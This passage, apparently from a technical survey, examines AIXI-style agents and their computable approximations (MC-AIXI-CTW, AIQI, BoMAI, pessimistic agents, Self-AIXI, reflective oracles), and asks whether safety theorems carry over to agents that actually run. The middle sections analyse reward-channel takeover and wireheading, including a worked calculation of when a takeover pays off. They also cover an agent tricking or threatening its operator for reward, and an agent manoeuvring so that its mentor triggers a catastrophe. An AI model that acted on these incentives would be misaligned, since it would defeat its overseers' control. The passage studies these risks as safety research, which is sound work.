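where $k$ is the number of switches between models in that sequence and $N$ is the number of models supplied in total. The average is over histories that the supplied models generate. If all the models are wrong about the real environment, the agent can satisfy this bound and still act badly. The theorem also assumes exact values, while the tested agent estimated them by tree search.

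### Training networks on random programs

These agents can run because they consider only trees or small sets of models. Another approach keeps Solomonoff's full range of programs and trains a neural network to imitate his predictor. Researchers run random programs on a universal Turing machine, stop each after a limited time, and train the network to predict the next symbol of each program's output.

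If three quarters of the outputs that begin with 0101 continue with a 0, the network minimizes its average log loss by assigning a probability of 3/4 to a 0 after 0101. Random programs produce outputs with the probabilities in Solomonoff's prior, so a network with the lowest possible loss would make Solomonoff's predictions, apart from the effect of the time limit.

In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and co-workers at Google DeepMind trained recurrent networks and transformers in this way and reported that such data can teach networks general prediction strategies. The argument about the lowest possible loss doesn't apply to the networks they trained, because training isn't guaranteed to reach that loss, and the size of the remaining errors on a given sequence is unknown. These networks also only predict, so an agent built on one would still need a planner.

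### Predicting rewards without a world model

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes AIQI-CTW, a program with neither a planner nor a model of the environment, so it runs no simulations to choose an action. It uses CTW to predict the total reward that will follow each action over a fixed number of cycles, given how the agent itself tends to behave. It takes the action with the highest predicted total, apart from occasional random actions.

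Kim and Lee compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, using eight random seeds. AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 cycles. To keep the computing time manageable, they ran MC-AIXI-CTW for only 10,000 cycles and reduced its simulations on the grid from 500 to 40. In Veness and colleagues' earlier experiments, MC-AIXI-CTW had needed 25,000 cycles on the grid and 5 million at Kuhn poker to come close to optimal play. Kim and Lee's comparison therefore gives evidence about performance with limited computing time, but it can't show which method would eventually play better.

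Kim and Lee prove that the ideal version of their agent eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem requires the agent to distinguish at least

$$M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

levels of total reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Even a shortfall of 1, which is no guarantee at all, requires more than ten levels. The tested agent used nine in rock-paper-scissors and Kuhn poker. It used 13 on the grid, which could at best guarantee a shortfall of no more than about 0.77. The proof also needs extra cycles between the totals that the agent learns from, and the experiments left these out.

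## Do safety arguments about AIXI carry over to agents that run?

Some safety arguments prove that a modified AIXI would behave safely, and others predict that AIXI itself would be dangerous. Both kinds usually assume unlimited computation and realizability. A program on a real computer has limited computation, and realizability may not hold for it. Either conclusion may therefore be false for the program.

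### Seizing the reward channel

AIXI receives its reward as a number that something in the world has to produce. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, consider an agent whose reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. AIXI's model class includes the hypothesis that the reward depends on the keypress, and they expect this hypothesis to dominate the agent's beliefs because it is true. If AIXI could then take over the keyboard and stop people from taking it back, it would do so and collect the maximum reward for the rest of its life, whether or not it completed its task.

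This behaviour is known as wireheading, after experiments in which rats could stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) reports that the rats preferred this to food, to the point of starvation. It also describes a "delusion box", a device in the environment that lets an agent alter its own observations and rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a simple version in which one tile of a grid world lets the agent replace all its rewards with a value near $10^{16}$.

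An agent's incentive to take over depends on how far ahead it plans and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.7 per cycle. A takeover earns nothing for 100 cycles, then 1 per cycle if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With $N$ cycles left and a 90% chance of success, the takeover has an expected reward of $0.9(N-100)$, which exceeds the $0.7N$ from honest work once $N$ is greater than 450. With a 60% chance, the takeover is never worthwhile.

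AIXI would also have to predict correctly that tampering works without ever having tried it. Until someone tampers with the keyboard, the hypotheses "reward follows the key" and "reward follows good work" predict the same percepts, except when the operator makes a mistake. AIXI's learning theorems cover only the actions it takes, so they do not imply that it will discover that tampering works. If its prior were dogmatic about honest work, AIXI would never tamper as long as that work earned enough reward. It is therefore plausible for many priors that AIXI would eventually seize the reward channel, but this cannot be a theorem about all universal machines.

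A weak approximation may not show the behaviour. If a takeover lowered reward at first and raised it only after 100 cycles, MC-AIXI-CTW with a horizon of four cycles would count only the loss. But it has the same goal as AIXI, and it could still find a shortcut by accident. On the *AIXIjs* grid, a random action could take it onto the special tile. If its reward encoding had room for a larger number, it could learn what the tile does and, after a reset, go straight back whenever the tile was within its horizon. Giving such an agent a longer horizon or a better model could make it start tampering without any change to its goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that people can easily see how such exploits raise reward, so there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not.

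One response to wireheading is to change the agent's goal. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats the reward signal as evidence about a utility function instead of maximizing the signal itself. They restrict the agent's actions by a condition on its beliefs, so designers do not need to list every form of wireheading. An approximation with a crude model would apply the same condition to less accurate beliefs.

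### The unambitious agent

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) keep the reward signal but try to remove any benefit from gaining power. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

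BoMAI plans only for reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then the operator has already given every reward that counts. An agent that understands this has no reason to seek power outside. The operator is present so that the agent can work on tasks that need a human judge, such as constructing a good argument, and this presence is not itself a safety measure.

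A second person, the mentor, does the exploring. In some episodes the mentor chooses all the actions, with a probability proportional to how much the agent expects to learn about the world and the mentor's policy. If $p_i$ is this probability in episode $i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i} p_i^2 \;\le\; \frac{\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\pi^h)\,w(\mu)}$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the designer chooses, $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior, and $w(\pi^h)$ and $w(\mu)$ are the prior weights of the mentor's true policy and the true environment. The bound exists because the agent starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. It can still be enormous. If both weights were $2^{-1000}$, it would contain a factor of $2^{2000}$. It also allows the mentor to keep taking over forever at a falling rate, for example with $p_i = 1/i$.

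The mentor gives BoMAI a performance guarantee that AIXI lacks. BoMAI's predictions become accurate for both its own policy and the mentor's, so in the limit it earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

### Why isolation is not enough

BoMAI could predict its rewards accurately and still have the wrong model of where they come from. Cohen and colleagues point out that it might model its reward as the number stored in the computer rather than the number the operator typed. Both hypotheses fit the history perfectly if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But the first hypothesis gives the agent an incentive to trick the operator into starting a process outside that will later change the stored number.

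Their solution is a prior over Turing machines, each with a small work tape for use during an episode and an unlimited tape for use only between episodes. Each additional cell on the small tape multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number $\beta$ below one. If a hypothesis has outside events affecting the current episode's reward, its machine must simulate them during the episode, which should take more cells. If outside events don't affect that reward, the machine can pause its simulation of the outside world until the episode ends.

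The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the reward matches some real quantity that the current episode's actions cannot affect through the outside world. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more space than the true environment. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually plans with benign models in every episode goes to one as $\beta$ goes to zero. The theorem does not bound how long this takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will learn early on that opening the door ends the reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

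Evidence for the assumption about space is thin. Cohen and colleagues compared ten standard reinforcement learning tasks, using the width of a successful neural network as a stand-in for memory. Tasks with more state variables generally had wider networks, from 8 units for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. However, another task with 24 variables needed only 400 units. The comparison is also between different tasks, whereas the assumption is about adding outside events to a model of the same room. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison as preliminary.

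If prediction suffix trees replaced BoMAI's Turing machines, the room would still be sealed and the agent would still plan for one episode at a time, so the outside world would still be useless for earning reward. But the theorem would no longer apply, because it requires the model class to contain the true environment, including everything outside the room that affects the operator between episodes. A tree also has no separate memory for use during an episode, so the penalty that favours benign models would have no counterpart. The agent might come to associate reward with a phrase that happens to influence what the operator does after leaving, and the theorem would not rule out this unplanned influence.

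Sampling a model from the posterior would cause a different problem. BoMAI plans with its single most probable model, and the theorem covers only that model. If a benign model and a harmful one make the same predictions about everything the agent observes, their relative weights never change. If the harmful one keeps 1% of the total weight, an agent that samples a model for each episode will plan with the harmful one in about 1% of episodes, forever.

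MC-AIXI-CTW's short horizon cannot replace BoMAI's episodes, because it moves forward with every cycle. One cycle before the door opens, an agent with a horizon of four would already be counting three rewards from the next episode, which it could try to influence through the outside world.

Even the ideal BoMAI need not be useful or honest. Cohen and colleagues note that it has an incentive to give convincing answers, which are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognize correct ones. It might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets high reward. They do not consider this extremely dangerous, because the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They prefer an agent with these failures to one that seeks power, because people can correct the failures by trial and error.

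### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that does not rely on a sealed room. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and selects the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$, such as 95% (unrelated to BoMAI's $\beta$). It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

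Suppose it has three models and a choice between a familiar action and a new one:

| Model | Probability | Value of familiar action | Value of new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that averages over the models, as AIXI does, values the new action at 0.864 and takes it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B, so it takes the new action too. With $\beta = 0.97$, it also considers C, so it chooses the familiar action.

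A pessimist would rarely explore, so this agent also has a mentor who can choose actions for it. In each cycle, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if the sampled mentor's value in the sampled world exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every action has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

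The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that has never happened, even if nobody has thought to describe it. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment and $c_E$ is a constant that depends on the event. The proof uses a model $\mu_E$ that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. This is much the same construction as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, except that the punishing model does not need a large weight. It only has to be among the models that the agent considers.

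Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ predicts as well as the true environment $\mu$, so its weight stays at $c_E$ times the weight of $\mu$. The chance that the weight of $\mu$ ever drops to a fraction $1/c$ of its starting value is at most $1/c$. If $\beta$ is close enough to one, $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays in the set the agent considers. An action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. This step would still hold with a short planning horizon, because the punishment in $\mu_E$ begins immediately.

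### How pessimistic is pessimistic enough?

Suppose a detector for the event adds 20 bits to the program for the true environment, and the prior penalises length as AIXI's does. Then $c_E$ is about one millionth. If the agent has watched the mentor long enough to give the true environment a weight of 1/2, $\beta$ must be within about five billionths of one to keep the risk below 1%. A realistic catastrophe would probably take far more than 20 bits to describe, since 20 bits is less than three characters of text. Designers who cannot describe the event cannot calculate $c_E$ either, so they know from the theorem that a suitable $\beta$ exists, but not its value.

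An agent with beliefs this cautious might depend on its mentor for a very long time. If it drew 1,000 models at random from its beliefs instead of ranking them all, the chance that $\mu_E$ was among them would be about 0.05%. The proof requires $\mu_E$ to be among the models considered in every cycle, so sampling on this scale removes the guarantee.

The theorem does not require an uncomputable agent. Cohen and Hutter use a class of models with limits on time and space, and give an algorithm for a nearly optimal version of the agent. But the class must contain the true environment and the variants $\mu_E$ for all the events it is supposed to cover. They concede that the agent is tractable only when the model class is very simple.

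Context trees do not provide these variants. Suppose an agent that plans one cycle ahead must choose between a familiar action, which earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and an action it has never tried. A tree that ignores the action predicts 0.9 for both. A tree that splits on the action has no data for the new one, so its KT estimator predicts 0.5. The worst case for the new action is therefore 0.5, and a pessimistic agent avoids it. If the familiar action earns the reward with probability only 0.1, the two trees predict 0.1 and 0.5 for the new action. Its worst case is now 0.1, the same as for the familiar action. No tree treats an untried action as a possible catastrophe, so the agent has no reason to avoid the new one.

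Replacing the KT estimator with a grid of possible biases would bring back hypotheses in which a new action almost always leads to zero reward. The tree would still have to identify the event from its recent context, so it could not detect a catastrophe that built up over more cycles than the context covers.

Even for the ideal agent, the theorem concerns who takes the last step toward an unprecedented event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns more. They prove that, whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent chooses heads often enough for an observer to become 99% certain that the coin is biased. Convincing the observer is an unprecedented event and easy to detect, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never makes the final choice that does it. The mentor must therefore usually make that choice, after the agent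 has skewed the count toward heads. Similarly, an agent could avoid causing a crash itself but hand control to the mentor once a crash was unavoidable. Designers would need to set $\beta$ high enough to cover the earlier event of getting into that position.

### Simulators in the prior

Paul Christiano has proposed a possible danger in the universal prior itself. The prior penalises programs for length but not running time. A short program might therefore simulate an entire universe in which intelligent beings evolve, realise that other worlds use the universal prior to make predictions, and try to manipulate those predictions. If such programs had enough weight, an agent using the prior would act on predictions that those beings had manipulated.

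Nobody has proved or disproved the argument. Cole Wyeth initially considered it weak because the simulators would have to make the world depart from its ordinary physics at some point, and different simulators would do so at different times and in different ways. Every observation without a departure also counts against them. He later found the argument plausible, although he regards it as a needlessly complicated example of how a bad prior can prevent exploration.

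The argument depends on unlimited computation. The speed prior $S_{Kt}$ counts each doubling of running time as one extra bit, so it would penalize a simulation of $10^{50}$ steps by about 166 bits. MC-AIXI-CTW avoids the problem because its models are prediction suffix trees, which cannot simulate a universe.

### Dropping an anvil on the computer

AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with its environment, but nothing in the environment can change its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. A program that approximates AIXI runs on a computer inside the world it acts on, so its actions can damage that computer. Critics argue that such a program would readily drop an anvil on its own hardware (the anvil problem), because AIXI gives zero probability to being part of its environment.

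AIXI can avoid the anvil without knowing that it is a computer, as long as it believes that dropping the anvil would end its rewards. Wyeth answers the claim that AIXI cannot conceive of its own death by pointing to programs in AIXI's model class that stop producing percepts. But an agent that is still running has never observed its own destruction, so it must learn about the danger indirectly.

Wyeth suggests that AIXI could learn from smaller accidents. If something interferes with the arm of a robot it controls, AIXI will observe that the arm's movements no longer match the actions it chose. It can then learn that the environment affects how well it can control its body. Wyeth also notes that people survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate, and suggests that evolution partly solved the problem with pain. Designers could imitate this by giving low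 reward for damage, but they would need sensors that detect the damage before it is fatal.

MC-AIXI-CTW is in a worse position than AIXI here. Its prior rules out death and every other permanent loss, so it cannot infer from small accidents that another could be fatal, and any of its random actions could drop the anvil.

Christiano has raised almost the opposite worry, that an AIXI approximation might learn enough physics to conclude that its computer determines its actions, so its choices make no difference. It would then base its decisions on strange scenarios in which its choices do matter. Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses receive its actions as a free input, so they don't need to explain physically where the actions come from. Wyeth also argues that hypotheses in which no choice matters add the same amount to every action's score, so they don't affect which action is chosen. This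 second reply does not fully answer Christiano's worry, because the remaining hypotheses could be the strange ones.

### When others can read the code

Nate Soares objects that AIXI could not learn to bargain with someone who reads its code. A trading partner might cooperate only if it sees that the agent is running a certain program, one that commits the agent to keeping its side of the deal. AIXI can choose its actions but not its internal computations, and it assumes that others see only its actions.

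Wyeth points out that AIXI has no code to read because it is not computable. Soares therefore applied the exposed-code objection to AIXItl, the version with limits on program length and time, which does have code. The objection is unusual because it applies to approximations but not to AIXI itself. Another approximation might behave differently from AIXItl.

Wyeth doubts that the problem matters much. He compares it to one facing a patient whose doctor offers treatment only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. Most people would fail too, because they cannot control individual neurons, though they can direct their attention. An AIXI approximation could have a similar ability. An inner agent would choose which computations an outer program runs and observe the results, so its thoughts would become part of its actions and percepts.

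Wyeth also thinks such situations almost never occur in practice. That may be true for people, but operators can copy a program, read it and test it on invented situations before deciding whether to use it. An agent whose model leaves this out could misunderstand why its operator treats it a certain way. How much this would matter depends on whether the agent could work out the connection from its percepts, which no theorem settles.

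### Joint AIXI

An agent inside the world should be able to explain its own actions by the same rules it uses for everything else. The most direct way to allow this is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and predict the whole sequence with Solomonoff's prior. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had generally assumed that this approach fails, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

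In joint AIXI, the agent's own action is evidence about which hypothesis is true. Suppose it gives equal belief to two hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Chance that the agent goes right | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 |

Ordinary AIXI does not update on its own action, so it values going right at 0.5. Joint AIXI treats going right as evidence favouring A by nine to one, so it values the action at 0.9, even though going right does not make A true.

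Joint AIXI's learning guarantee is also weaker. The agent's policy is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them need describe its actions correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Their test environment returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. Ordinary AIXI's mixture always gives the correct rewards at least some fixed positive probability, so its total error is limited. For joint AIXI, there is a sequence of actions for which the probability of the correct rewards falls to zero, and its mixture can keep making errors forever even in this simple environment.

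They also prove that if the predictor rescales its probabilities at each step to add up to one, as Solomonoff did, it eventually predicts every deterministic environment in the class correctly, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to random environments is an open problem. It is also unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose the actions that make its predictions fail, since the proof that they can fail shows only that such actions exist.

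No computable sequence of actions can cause this failure in the test environment. More generally, if a program chooses the actions and the environment is computable, some computable distribution generates the whole history, including the actions, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to all of it. The negative result therefore would not apply to a running agent that used the ideal joint mixture, but no running agent can use it. A real agent needs a computable predictor, which may be too simple to describe the agent that contains it. Reflective oracles and Self-AIXI are more elaborate attempts to give an agent hypotheses that include itself.

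### A world larger than the agent

An agent's computer is a small part of the world, so it cannot store a complete model of everything around it, let alone compare many such models. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI, for example, has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, because its proofs require the model class to include the true environment.

Prediction can still work without this assumption, because the general bound for Bayesian mixtures allows for models that are slightly wrong. The safety theorems for BoMAI and the pessimistic agent don't, because both proofs require the true environment to keep a positive posterior weight. If that environment's prior weight is zero, the pessimistic agent's bound involves division by zero. A nearly correct model doesn't restore the guarantee, because it could be accurate about everything the agent has seen and still be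 wrong about a dangerous action.

A small agent may also be unable to work out what its own models imply. Abram Demski criticises Solomonoff induction for leaving out the uncertainty that comes from unfinished calculations. A chess player who knows all the rules can still be unsure whether a position is lost. Similarly, a pessimistic agent might have a model that implies disaster but lack the time to work that out before acting. Wyeth accepts that the criticism is probably correct but still regards AIXI as a useful limit for agents with growing resources.

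The table sorts the arguments by what happens when a program replaces the ideal agent.

| Argument | What changes in a running agent | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward maximizer gains from controlling its reward channel | It may lack the foresight to find or value a takeover, but its goal is the same | Yes, as an incentive; whether the agent acts on it depends on its abilities |
| Isolation and separate episodes make outside power useless to BoMAI | Nothing, if the room is sealed and planning stops when the episode ends | Yes, as a fact about the set-up |
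| BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models | Trees lack the special prior, and sampling can select a harmful model | No |
| The pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events | Trees leave out the models that predict disaster, and sampling usually misses them | No for context trees; undecided for richer computable classes |
| Simulated civilizations manipulate the agent's predictions | Limits on computation penalise or exclude the simulations | No for context trees; undecided for richer classes |
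| The agent destroys its own hardware | It can damage itself by random exploration, and trees cannot represent its death | Yes, more strongly than for AIXI |
| The agent cannot bargain with someone who reads its code | Unlike AIXI, it has code | Applies only to running agents; its importance is undecided |
| Joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment | Its actions are computable, but so is its predictor | Not in its original form; undecided for computable predictors |
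| The world is too large for the agent to model | Its memory and time are limited | Yes; it undermines both safety theorems |

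## Can guarantees be proved for agents that can be computed?

A reader of Cole Wyeth's defence of AIXI objected to using it in safety arguments because a proof about one approximation of AIXI would cover only that approximation, and extending the result to another would take a further theorem. Wyeth accepted the point and said that he should address it. The reader also claimed that uncomputability puts a contradiction into every proof that relies on AIXI, and Wyeth did not see how. This claim is wrong, because an uncomputable function is still a well-defined mathematical object, and a contradiction appears only if a proof assumes that some program computes it.

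Guarantees about AIXI's first $n$ cycles would carry over, with a small error, to a program that was almost certain to choose AIXI's action after any history, but no such program exists. Suppose that, after any history, a program's next action differs from AIXI's with probability at most $\delta$. Then the probability of any event within $n$ cycles differs between the two agents by at most $n\delta$. If $\delta$ were one in a million, a safety result about AIXI's first 1,000 cycles would hold for the program with an error of at most 0.1%. But no program meets this condition for any $\delta$ below 1/2. If one did, its most likely action would always be AIXI's, and a second program could compute AIXI by finding that action, which is impossible because AIXI is not computable.

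A useful transfer theorem therefore has to allow some differences in behaviour, but it must guarantee more than closeness in value. If two actions are worth 0.700 and 0.699, an agent guaranteed to come within 0.01 of the best value may always take the second. This matters if the second action causes harm that the reward doesn't reflect.

### Legg's limit on prediction

The alternative is to prove guarantees for computable agents directly. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2018; first published in 2006) limits what such guarantees can cover by showing that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. As in the argument about speed priors, a second program can run the predictor and always print the opposite of its prediction, so the predictor is wrong every time. If the predictor guesses randomly, the second program prints whichever bit the predictor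 is less likely to guess, so the predictor does no better than chance.

Legg notes that such results extend to reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. For any computable agent, we can build a computable environment in which it earns at most about 1/2 per cycle, while a policy that knows the sequence earns 1. No computable agent is therefore asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. A guarantee of asymptotic optimality must cover a smaller class of environments or apply to an agent that no ordinary program can implement.

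A predictor can learn a smaller class, such as all sequences with programs of up to $n$ bits, but Legg proves that it must itself have at least about $n$ bits. If it were much shorter, the sequence that defeats it would also have a short program and so would belong to the class. Predictors of little more than $n$ bits can learn this class by storing one number, the count of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. Suppose the count is 37. To predict the next bit, the predictor runs all the programs until 37 of them have printed that bit, then follows one that agrees with the data so far. Eventually only the 37 endless programs can have printed enough, so the predictor stops making mistakes. But no algorithm can compute this count for every $n$.

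For large enough $n$, a given formal system cannot even prove that any particular predictor has this ability. If it could, a short program could search through all the system's proofs, find such a predictor and print it. That program would describe the predictor in far fewer than $n$ bits, which is impossible. Legg estimates that the limit is around 1,000 bits for reasonable formal systems, and concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental.

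These negative results rely on sequences that are extremely slow to compute. Legg also shows that one fixed, simple predictor learns every sequence whose first $n$ symbols take fewer than $2^n$ steps to generate, for all large $n$. This predictor runs every short program for an exponential number of steps, so it is far too slow to use. The obstacle for any environment that a real computer could simulate is therefore the time needed to learn it.

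### Two agents that keep exploring

The other option is to keep AIXI's large model class and accept an agent that is only limit computable. Even then, AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, because it can stop exploring too early. Thompson sampling corrects this by drawing one hypothesis at random and acting on it for a whole effective horizon before drawing again.

In the toy example from the beginning, program A had 4/5 of the weight and program B had 1/5, and an agent with a horizon of one step always went left. A Thompson sampling agent with the same horizon draws B one time in five, and when it does, it goes right and learns which program is true. The chance that it never goes right in 20 draws is about 1%.

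With a larger class, the true environment almost surely keeps some fixed positive weight, so the agent keeps drawing it from time to time. Each time, it follows the optimal policy long enough to see what that policy achieves. Leike and his co-authors proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero in every environment of a countable class. This expectation averages over possible histories, so on a single history the agent may still act on a false hypothesis for an effective horizon every so often, forever. An ordinary program can run Thompson sampling with a small class of simple environments, as in the maze tests by Aslanides and colleagues, but Legg's argument rules this out for the class of all computable environments.

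Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores more deliberately. It calculates how much information it can expect to gain by exploring for an effective horizon. If this is above a threshold, it explores for that long. Otherwise, it acts like AIXI for one cycle. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent has only a finite amount to learn. With 1,000 bits to learn and a threshold of 0.1 bits, for example, it could expect to explore at most about 10,000 times. The threshold falls slowly towards zero, so the agent never stops exploring permanently, but exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time.

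The gap between BayesExp's value and the optimal value, averaged over the cycles so far, provably goes to zero if the effective horizon does not grow too fast. The gap can still be large in occasional cycles. Leike and Hutter showed that a version with approximate values is limit computable, so this guarantee is achievable at the same level of computability as epsilon-optimal AIXI. Both agents achieve their guarantees by exploring actions that AIXI would avoid, including some that lead into traps.

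### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

These agents still assume realizability, which fails when the environment contains an agent as powerful as they are. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem. If Alice's model of the world must include Bob, and Bob's must include Alice, neither can simply simulate the other, because each simulation would have to contain another, and so on forever.

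A reflective oracle solves the problem by answering queries from both the agents and their environments. They can query whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given $p$, and that program may query the oracle too. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of outputting 1 is above $p$, and no if the probability of outputting 0 is above $1-p$. Otherwise, it may answer at random.

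The oracle avoids the usual contradiction because it can answer at random. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

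The proof that AIXI is uncomputable uses an environment that simulates the agent and rewards it for choosing a different action from the simulation. With a reflective oracle, the agent can know this environment and still have a consistent policy. If there are two actions, the agent and its simulation each choose either action half the time, and their choices differ in half of all cycles. Always choosing the same action would not be optimal, because the agent could do better by switching.

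No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, since it would yield a computable predictor of all computable sequences, which cannot exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* proves that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists for programs with any finite set of outputs. The proof builds the oracle from a sequence of finite tables that answer queries with increasing precision. After the tenth table, later refinements can change a probability by less than 1/1024 in total. However, an earlier table may turn out to be one that cannot be extended, and the search then has to revise it.

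Reflective AIXI is a version of AIXI whose model class includes environments that use the oracle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that it is no harder to compute than these environments, so it can have hypotheses that include itself. It also has a randomised anytime algorithm, which no one has shown for exact AIXI. They consider it a serious weakness that the agent's computation is unlimited, because this makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own program.

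Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to construct limit-computable agents for unknown games with several players. The agents use Thompson sampling, and the probability that each agent's policy is within any chosen margin of the best response to the others goes to one. AIXI-like agents may fail to do this, because dogmatic priors can stop them from testing what the other players would do. Another drawback is that the result requires every agent to use the same reflective oracle, although many exist. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, objects in her 2023 overview of the learning-theoretic agenda that this amounts to having a central designer make the agents compatible.

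### Agents that predict their own behaviour

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids the expectimax tree by learning a model of its own policy as well as of its environment. For each action, it predicts the reward it would get by taking that action once and then behaving as it expects itself to behave, and it chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. As its choices improve, it predicts better futures for itself, and these predictions improve its later choices.

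If Self-AIXI predicts that it will act badly later, that prediction can be self-fulfilling. The simple planner in the Extended Tiger task never stood up because it assumed that it would open a random door afterwards. Self-AIXI could likewise avoid an action because it expects to make mistakes afterwards, and so never find out that it would do better. Catt and co-workers proved that the agent becomes optimal only under extra assumptions, which Wyeth criticised as unjustified.

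Kim and Lee remove these assumptions by making the agent act at random with a small constant probability $\tau$. The agent then takes each action with a probability of at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions. With four actions and $\tau = 0.0001$, each action has a probability of at least 1 in 40,000, and each pair of consecutive actions at least 1 in 1.6 billion. Being badly wrong about the result of any such pair would add a small but fixed amount to the agent's overall prediction error. Since that error goes to zero, the agent must eventually be right about every short departure from its usual behaviour.

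The second half of the proof gets from single actions to whole plans. Let $g(h)$ be the most the agent could gain after history $h$ by changing only its next action, and let $G(h)$ be its total shortfall from the optimal value. Then

$$G(h) \le g(h) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,[G(h')]$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $h'$ is the history one cycle later, after a suitably chosen action. Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that if $g$ is always small, $G$ is at most about $g/(1-\gamma)$. For Self-AIXI, the remaining shortfall comes from the random actions and is at most $2\tau/(1-\gamma)$ in the limit. With a discount factor of 0.99 and one random action in 1,000 cycles, this is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

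The theorem assumes that the agent's policy class contains the agent's own policy. A reflective oracle can provide such a class, but prediction suffix trees generally cannot.

### Doing without a model of the world

Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), is the ideal version of AIQI-CTW. Like that program, it predicts only the total discounted reward over the next $H$ cycles, rounded to one of $M$ levels. Unlike AIXI, it must wait $H$ more cycles to learn the result of each prediction. It therefore uses $N$ predictors in turn, each making a prediction every $N$ cycles, once the result of its previous one is known.

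The proof also requires $N$ to be larger than $H$. It considers plans that depart from the agent's usual behaviour for many cycles, and the extra cycles allow a predictor to assess such a plan before another result is due. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem asks for these settings:

| Allowed shortfall $\varepsilon$ | Random actions, at most | Levels of reward $M$, at least | Prediction horizon $H$ | Predictors $N$, at least |
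|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 757 | 987 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 917 | 1,307 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,146 | 1,765 |

With probability one, AIQI's shortfall eventually falls to $\varepsilon$ or less and stays there. This guarantee is stronger than those for Thompson sampling and BayesExp. It requires a randomized policy, because Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy achieves it in all computable environments for any $\varepsilon$ below 1/4. After enough experience, AIQI's value under the universal mixture, which is what AIXI maximizes, is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

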